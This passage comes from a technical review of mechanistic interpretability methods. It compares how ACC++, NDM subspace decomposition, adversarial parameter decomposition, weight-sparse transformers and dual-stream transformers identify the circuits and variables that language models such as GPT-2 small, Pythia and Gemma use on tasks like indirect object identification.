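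They described each circuit by its edges and the singular directions those edges use. The distance between two circuits is the share of these items that appears in only one of them. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M they clustered by wording, and in Gemma-2 2B neither name order nor wording separated them cleanly. Comparing only the components separated the prompts less well, so some of the variation is in the directions rather than in which heads take part.

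Name mover 9.9 appears in both GPT-2 clusters, but the signals arriving at its query token point in roughly opposite directions. Franco and colleagues interpret this as two mechanisms. In BABA prompts, four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, head 8.6 adds a matching signal at the final token, and 9.9 attends to "Kelly". In ABBA prompts, the signals have more general descriptions, such as tokens that repeat or mirror an earlier element.

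A simpler possibility is that opposite signals may be two values of one variable, the position of the repeated name, which is exactly what differs between ABBA and BABA. Merullo and colleagues could make 9.9 avoid either the first or the second name by moving along a single direction. But this can't explain everything. The distance between circuits ignores the sign of a signal, so a change of sign alone wouldn't have produced two clusters. The signals on the key side of 9.9 are also nearly unrelated between the two orders, not opposite.

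An interchange intervention could help settle this. If the signals at the query token carry the repeated name's position, copying them from an ABBA prompt into a BABA prompt should make head 9.9 attend to the wrong name. If the two mechanisms are incompatible, the swap should have a less predictable effect.

Other differences between circuits have more ordinary causes. In Pythia-160M, head 4.5 is active at an extra place when the people are "commuting to the station", probably because the sentence then contains a second "to". Different heads can also have similar roles. In GPT-2 small, head 3.2 receives nearly the same query-side signals in the BABA circuit as head 4.7 does in the ABBA circuit. This suggests that the two heads respond to similar information, although a list of heads would show them as different parts.

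### The same heads in four languages

Franco and colleagues also translated four IOI templates into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced 800 prompts in mGPT, a multilingual model. Mostly the same heads and MLPs were active in every language. When they compared edges and directions, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped by language alone.

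Circuits for related languages were more alike. Across the six pairs of languages in mGPT, the distance between circuits correlated with the languages' syntactic distance (0.83) and their distance in the family tree (0.88). The correlations for Gemma-2 2B were 0.80 and 0.84. These numbers are suggestive at best, because there were only six pairs and other kinds of linguistic distance showed no significant correlation in Gemma-2 2B.

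These results bear on whether a head is a suitable unit, because a researcher who recorded only which heads matter would conclude that the model solves the task the same way in all four languages. The directions show that the same heads respond to partly different signals across languages. It is less clear that the signals represent different variables. The Spanish test sentences contain the pronoun "le", which has no counterpart in the English ones, so some of the difference may come from sentence structure. Copying a signal from an English prompt into its Spanish translation would test whether the model can use it in both languages.

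### Do singular directions match features?

ACC++ assumes that the singular directions of the QK matrix are a sensible place to look for signals. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, give a theoretical reason for this. They trained a toy model both to store 20 features in 10 dimensions and to attend to a token when the query token contained one particular feature and the key token contained another. After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value, and its two singular directions matched the two features.

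They also prove a more general result for a head that looks for one pair of features. If Σ_X is the sum of x xᵀ over all features x that can occur in the query token, and x_1 is the one the head looks for, then the trained head's singular direction is

u_1 ∝ Σ_X⁻¹ x_1

When the features are spread evenly over all directions, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity and u_1 points along x_1. Otherwise, u_1 and x_1 point in different directions. Suppose the only features are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the head detects the first. The formula gives u_1 = (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the second feature. This singular direction differs from the first feature because the head has learned to detect that feature without responding to the second.

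u_1 is still the right direction for tracing attention because it determines what the head responds to, but it can be the wrong one for interpreting or changing the feature. Moving one unit along (0.8, −0.6) adds 1.25 of the first feature and removes 0.75 of the second, which another component may use.

A head's singular directions are always orthogonal, while superposition requires features that overlap. If a head detects several overlapping features, at most one of them can match a singular direction exactly. Training removed this conflict in the toy model. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, the relevant features became nearly orthogonal, and all of them lined up with singular directions. This happened because the model was also trained to reconstruct its features, which favored keeping them apart.

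A real model has less freedom to keep features orthogonal than the toy model, which has only one head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads that share 768 dimensions, and features that are orthogonal for one head may overlap for another. When Franco and colleagues gave the toy model's head more features to detect than it had dimensions, some features had to share directions, although most singular directions still matched a feature.

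The 20-pair experiment also avoided a difficult case by making each pair slightly less important than the one before. If two pairs matter equally, their singular values can be equal. SVD can then return any rotated version of the two directions, because the weights don't determine which version is right.

To see how much uneven features matter, they measured the unevenness of sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 and imposed similar levels on the toy model. Near the highest level, the average cosine similarity between features and singular directions was still above 0.75. A similarity of 0.75 is an angle of about 41 degrees, so a singular direction can help in the search for a feature but is too far from it to be treated as the feature itself.

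Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers tested a consequence of the hypothesis. If singular directions match features, and only a few features cause a head to attend, then a few terms should dominate the relative attention. In Pythia-160M, this pattern emerged during training in the heads of the IOI circuit. It disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular directions but kept the singular values. The largest terms often belonged to the smallest singular values, so a few large singular values can't explain the pattern.

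The random rotation is a better control than counting terms. It shows that singular directions are specially related to what these heads respond to. But it doesn't show that each direction corresponds to one concept, or that no other set of directions would do better.

### What the attention criterion leaves out

ACC++ doesn't always find the smallest explanation, because it ranks the pieces once and removes them in that order. Suppose three pieces contribute to the scores of "Mary", "John" and "store" as follows:

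| Piece | Mary | John | store | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.384 |
| Y | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0.288 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 0 | −0.096 |

The total is (3, 0, 0), so "Mary" again gets 0.909 of the attention. With a threshold of 0.5, the method first removes X, which lowers this to 0.58, and then removes Y. But removing Y alone would have been enough, because the scores would then be (3, 3, 0) and "Mary" would get 0.49. The circuit would include X although the smallest explanation contains only Y.

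A more basic limit is that the criterion concerns attention, not the answer. The method estimates how one head's attention would change if certain pieces were missing and everything else stayed fixed. If head 9.9 stopped attending to "Mary", other heads might compensate, as they do when researchers remove the name movers. Showing that signals affect the answer therefore requires interventions that measure IOI performance, which Franco and colleagues report for sets of signals but not for every edge in a graph.

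Attention also explains only where a head gets its information. In the IOI circuit, the duplicate-token heads affect what the S-inhibition heads copy from the second "John". ACC++ can explain why head 8.6 attends to that token, but it doesn't trace what determines the content 8.6 copies from there, such as whether the repeated name came first or second. A component that changes only this content can be missing from the graph, even if it computes the variable the researcher is looking for.

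The trace also stops at MLPs. On the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma-2 2B answers "Austin". The graph shows that the MLP in layer 17 writes a signal at "is" that makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas", and that the head then moves information about "Austin" to the end of the prompt. The graph doesn't show which earlier components caused the MLP to write that signal.

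*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes UNPACK, a method that continues through MLPs. It starts from the answer's logit and passes credit back through heads and individual neurons, without using singular directions. On GPT-2 small, it recovered the three kinds of composition in the IOI circuit and gave the correct name the most credit on 97% of prompts. Singular directions therefore aren't essential for finding which components are connected, though UNPACK doesn't isolate the direction that carries a signal. After its first step, it also divides a head's credit among tokens by attention weight alone, whether or not the information copied from a token affected the answer.

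## Finding units without naming the variable first

DAS can find a subspace that doesn't correspond to any head or neuron, but the researcher must name the variable first. ACC++ needs no named variable, but it searches only the singular directions of one head at a time. Some researchers have tried to avoid both restrictions by dividing up activation space or the weights. Others train new models whose parts are easier to match to variables.

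### Splitting activation space into independent parts

A variable has only one value at a time, so the previous token can't be both "John" and "Mary". *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) argues that a model can therefore give the values of one variable overlapping directions with little interference. Values of different variables do occur together, so the model should give them directions that don't overlap. Activation space would then consist of orthogonal subspaces, one for each variable, with superposition only inside them.

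They first checked this in a toy network that stores 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. When each group was active on 75% of inputs, features from different groups ended up at right angles. When each was active on only 25%, and both together on about 6%, the groups overlapped somewhat.

Their method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), looks for such subspaces in a trained model. Like DAS, it learns a rotation R of the activations, but it never uses the model's answers. It divides the rotated coordinates into blocks and minimises

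loss(R) = Σ_s (average distance from an activation to its nearest neighbour within block s)

Suppose a model stores two yes-or-no variables along two axes, which gives the activations (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). On each axis, every activation has the same value as one other, so all the nearest-neighbor distances are 0. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the values along one new axis are 0, 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41, with an average nearest-neighbor distance of 0.35. The other new axis has the same average, so the loss rises to 0.71. The original axes have the lower loss because each one reflects a single variable.

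Small distances between neighbours indicate low entropy. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole space, so lowering the entropy within the blocks reduces the information they share. In GPT-2 small, NDM starts with blocks of 32 dimensions and merges any two that still share too much information.

### Testing the blocks in GPT-2 small

Huang and Hahn tested the blocks on circuits other researchers had already described. In each test, they altered one piece of information in a prompt and replaced one block at a time with its values from the altered prompt. If a single block holds the information, replacing that block should produce nearly all of the effect.

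Huang and Hahn measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. It is 0 if all blocks have the same effect and close to 1 if one block has all the effect. They regard values above 0.6 as good. The table compares NDM with subspaces made from clusters of sparse autoencoder features. "Per dimension" means that they divided each block's effect by its number of dimensions before computing the coefficient.

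| Information | NDM | NDM, per dimension | Feature clusters | Feature clusters, per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, after layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Position of the repeated name, after layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Position of the repeated name, after layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| The repeated name itself, after layer 8 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
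| Starting year in Greater-Than, after layer 9 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

NDM leads the feature clusters only after the scores are divided by size. Without that division, the two score about the same on average, and the feature clusters do better on both signals that the IOI name movers read. The division matters because a very large block can contain almost everything and so score well without isolating any variable. When the scores are divided by variance instead, NDM averages 0.71 overall and the feature clusters 0.56. Principal components reach at most 0.38, and random directions reach 0.21.

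Huang and Hahn chose NDM's settings by trying 24 combinations on these same five tests, so 0.71 is probably too high an estimate for a new circuit. They tuned the feature clusters on the tests as well. The partition also depends on the text that supplies the activations. With a different collection of web text, NDM's average fell to 0.61.

The swaps are fairly good causal evidence. Replacing one 64-dimensional block lowered the probability of a valid year by about 30 percentage points, while no other block lowered it by more than 5.4. NDM also doesn't use the answer to find the blocks, so it can't have put together an unused pathway to change it. But a high Gini coefficient doesn't show that a block holds only the variable under test. For example, the block for the starting year seems to hold whatever the induction heads copy, not just years.

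To interpret the blocks, Huang and Hahn searched over a million activations for ones that pointed in a similar direction within a block. For the word "a" in a text about a software licence, four blocks after layer 4 held the current token, the previous token ("under"), the position in the text (about 118) and the topic. The blocks kept these roles on other inputs. Two of the 11 blocks had no clear meaning, and neither did the block after layer 8 that had the largest effect on the position test. A unit can therefore have a causal effect even if example texts don't reveal what it holds.

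### Separating context from stored knowledge

For larger models, Huang and Hahn used prompts that contradict facts the model learned in training. One prompt includes the false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model must later complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". Qwen2.5-1.5B gives the answer from the prompt about 60% of the time, and otherwise tends to answer "Physics".

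They replaced either both mentions of Planck with an invented name, which makes the model's stored knowledge useless, or only the first mention, which breaks the link to the false statement. When they copied one 256-dimensional block from prompts with both mentions replaced, Qwen always gave the answer from the text. Copying the same block from prompts with only the first mention replaced left the rate of stored answers unchanged. A 64-dimensional block showed the reverse pattern. Some blocks in Gemma 2 2B also mainly affected one route to an answer, either stored knowledge or the text, whereas random blocks and principal components usually affected both.

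The results separate two routes through the model but don't identify the variables. A block that affects only stored answers might hold the retrieved fact or the person's identity, which the model needs to look up the fact. Huang and Hahn acknowledge this ambiguity.

The NDM evaluation leaves out RAVEL's requirement to separate a city's country from its continent, because the two are so closely related that NDM might merge them. Here NDM's goal differs from that of DAS. Two variables can have separate causal roles even if they are strongly correlated, but NDM looks for independent blocks, so it has no reason to separate them.

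### Circuits of subspaces and graphs of features

Huang and Hahn propose using the blocks as nodes in a new kind of circuit. The weights of a head would show which blocks its queries, keys and values read and which block it writes to. An induction head's keys, for example, should read the previous-token block. The connections would be the same for every prompt because the blocks and weights don't depend on the input. Huang and Hahn have not yet built such a circuit. Its connections, like composition scores, would show only what a head could read.

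Sparse autoencoders and transcoders use a single direction as their unit. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP layer using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues used transcoder features to draw attribution graphs. Each graph covers one prompt and estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

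A single feature often corresponds to one value of a variable rather than the variable itself. Suppose one feature means "the previous token is John" and another means "the previous token is Mary". To change John to Mary, an experimenter has to turn the first feature off and the second on. Changing only one leaves the model with both names or neither. The dictionary doesn't indicate which features belong together, so the experimenter has to work out which ones represent the possible names. Replacing a whole block changes the value without requiring the experimenter to group features.

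Orthogonal blocks also cannot separate groups of features that share the same space, whatever the rotation. In one version of the toy network, Huang and Hahn stored four groups of features in only 10 dimensions, and two of the groups ended up overlapping this way. An overcomplete dictionary can still give every feature its own direction.

Feature graphs also miss some of what matters most for communication between heads. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) that the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues don't fully explain attention patterns. The connections between features are too noisy to read from the weights alone, so a clean circuit requires a new calculation for each prompt.

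### Splitting the weights

Transcoders have a different architecture from the layers they replace, so a graph of their features may describe the replacement rather than the original. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid this by dividing up the original model's weights. They trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and split every weight matrix except the embedding and unembedding:

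W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Piece c reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c (Bushnaq and colleagues write activations as columns, not rows). Training keeps the remainder Δ small. Unlike singular directions, the pieces need not be orthogonal, and a matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns. Which pieces the method learns depends on their effect on the model's output.

For every token, a separate network predicts each piece's importance, g_c, between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by a mask value m_c between g_c and 1 and penalises any change in the model's predictions. A piece with importance 1 is therefore left unchanged, while one with importance 0 can be multiplied by any value from 0 to 1. Other penalties keep the number of important pieces low.

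Some masks are random. Others come from an adversarial search for the permitted mask values that do the most damage, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues call the method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it. VPD counts both as important, whereas a method that only removes all unneeded pieces together could discard them.

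This requirement also makes VPD less likely to split one mechanism into many narrow pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In their transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

The main decomposition has about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 matter at any token. Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The adversary can do far more damage, with a KL divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160 steps. So the pieces that VPD labels unimportant can still matter in some combinations.

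### Attention shared between heads

Every query and key piece in layer 1 spreads its weight across at least two of the layer's six heads. This is only weak evidence that the heads share computation, because VPD splits their matrices jointly and its training does not favour pieces confined to a single head.

Bushnaq and colleagues found stronger evidence in attention to the previous token. Head 1 gives about 60% of its attention to that token, so someone studying whole heads would call it the previous-token head. But when they removed one particular query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece had no visible effect.

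That piece matters on 96.7% of tokens, and the key piece it interacts with matters on 99.8%. Because both are almost always active, they probably carry little information about the text, and they look more like general machinery for attending to nearby tokens than like a variable. A more selective query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" after words such as "it" and "there". Most of its weight is in head 3, with some in head 5 and very little elsewhere, so functions differ in how widely they are spread across heads.

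If several heads attend to the previous token, they could all copy the same information from it or each copy something different. To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads' OV matrices read from and write to, giving more weight to directions along which the activations vary. Compared with random subspaces, the overlap was about the same or slightly lower for the subspaces the heads read from, and about the same or slightly higher for those they write to.

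This pattern would fit heads that each collect different information, but Bushnaq and colleagues call the effects very weak. The phrase "non-overlapping subspaces" in their heading is too strong, because random subspaces also overlap. The result doesn't contradict Wang's map, which compares what earlier heads write with what later heads read.

### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that could predict "her" with all the others switched off. They found six pieces, which raised the probability to 0.895. Four of them carry the princess's gender to the word "lost" through attention in layer 3, and the other two respond to the verb.

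By the usual standard for circuits, these six pieces explain the prediction. But when an adversary chose which of the other pieces to switch back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that took the adversary into account kept 150 pieces, and even then the adversary could reduce the probability to 0.443. Six pieces are enough to produce the answer, but other pieces also affect it. The figure of 150 may overstate how many matter, because an adversary can exploit interference that would rarely affect the intact model.

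Interventions on the intact model give more direct evidence that the pieces are causal. Removing one of the six, in the output matrix of layer 3's attention, changed the top prediction from "her" to "his". Bushnaq and colleagues also edited what another piece writes when the model sees the start of an emoticon, so that the model completed emoticons with "o". The piece had the effect they predicted, though they had chosen an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects.

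VPD restricts each piece to one direction in and one direction out, so researchers still have to reassemble a variable with many values from several pieces. In a prompt containing "< u , v >", eight value pieces in layer 1 respond at the opening bracket. Some respond only to angle brackets, and others to delimiters in general. Bushnaq and colleagues can cluster pieces that tend to matter at the same token, but this misses pieces that work together at different tokens, such as an induction head's query and key.

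### Training models with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train transformers in which most weights are zero, instead of looking for better units in an existing model. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Sparse weights give the residual stream's coordinates a special status that they lack in an ordinary transformer. Rotating the stream would make many of the zero weights nonzero, so the rotated model would no longer be sparse. A single coordinate can therefore be a reasonable place to look for a variable.

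Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything outside it fixed at its average value. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same loss on code.

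The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One MLP neuron detects quotation marks. Another distinguishes single from double marks, so in this circuit the variable "type of quotation mark" matches a single neuron. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type.

In another circuit, a head averages a signal for opening brackets over all earlier tokens and writes the result to one coordinate of the stream, which represents the list's nesting depth. If this account is correct, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

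Switching off only the circuits' nodes also badly damaged task performance, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. But in more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions. One circuit, which tracks whether a Python variable is a set or a string, uses seven attention channels in two heads.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

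Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and they don't expect the method to reach the most capable models. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A similar test on colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect.

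### Separating the streams

In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) change the architecture instead of limiting the number of weights. They split the residual stream into two vectors of the same size. Attention writes only to the token stream, which starts as the token embeddings, and the MLPs write only to the context stream, which starts at zero. Queries, keys and MLPs read the sum of the two streams, but the heads copy information only from the token stream.

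The architecture can also limit how heads exchange information. Each head can work in its own channel, or heads can exchange whole channels, with a single number setting the strength of each exchange. In models with fewer than 30 million parameters, separate channels throughout raised the loss by 7.9%, from 2.42 to 2.62. Exchanging whole channels, which Kerce and Fox applied only to attention, raised it by 2.5%. The comparison model also had two streams, so these figures exclude the effect of splitting the stream, which raised the loss by about 3% in a separate experiment.

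Kerce and Fox removed one stream at a time from a trained model to test whether the streams serve different functions. Removing the token stream raised the loss by 36%, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. Replacing the token stream with random token embeddings raised it by 28%. Kerce and Fox describe this replacement as worse than removing the stream, but the increase they report is smaller.

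Testing whether either stream holds a particular variable would require interchange interventions on a task with known variables, such as IOI. The split also fixes in advance where attention and the MLPs can write, so a variable they both contribute to has to be spread over the two streams.
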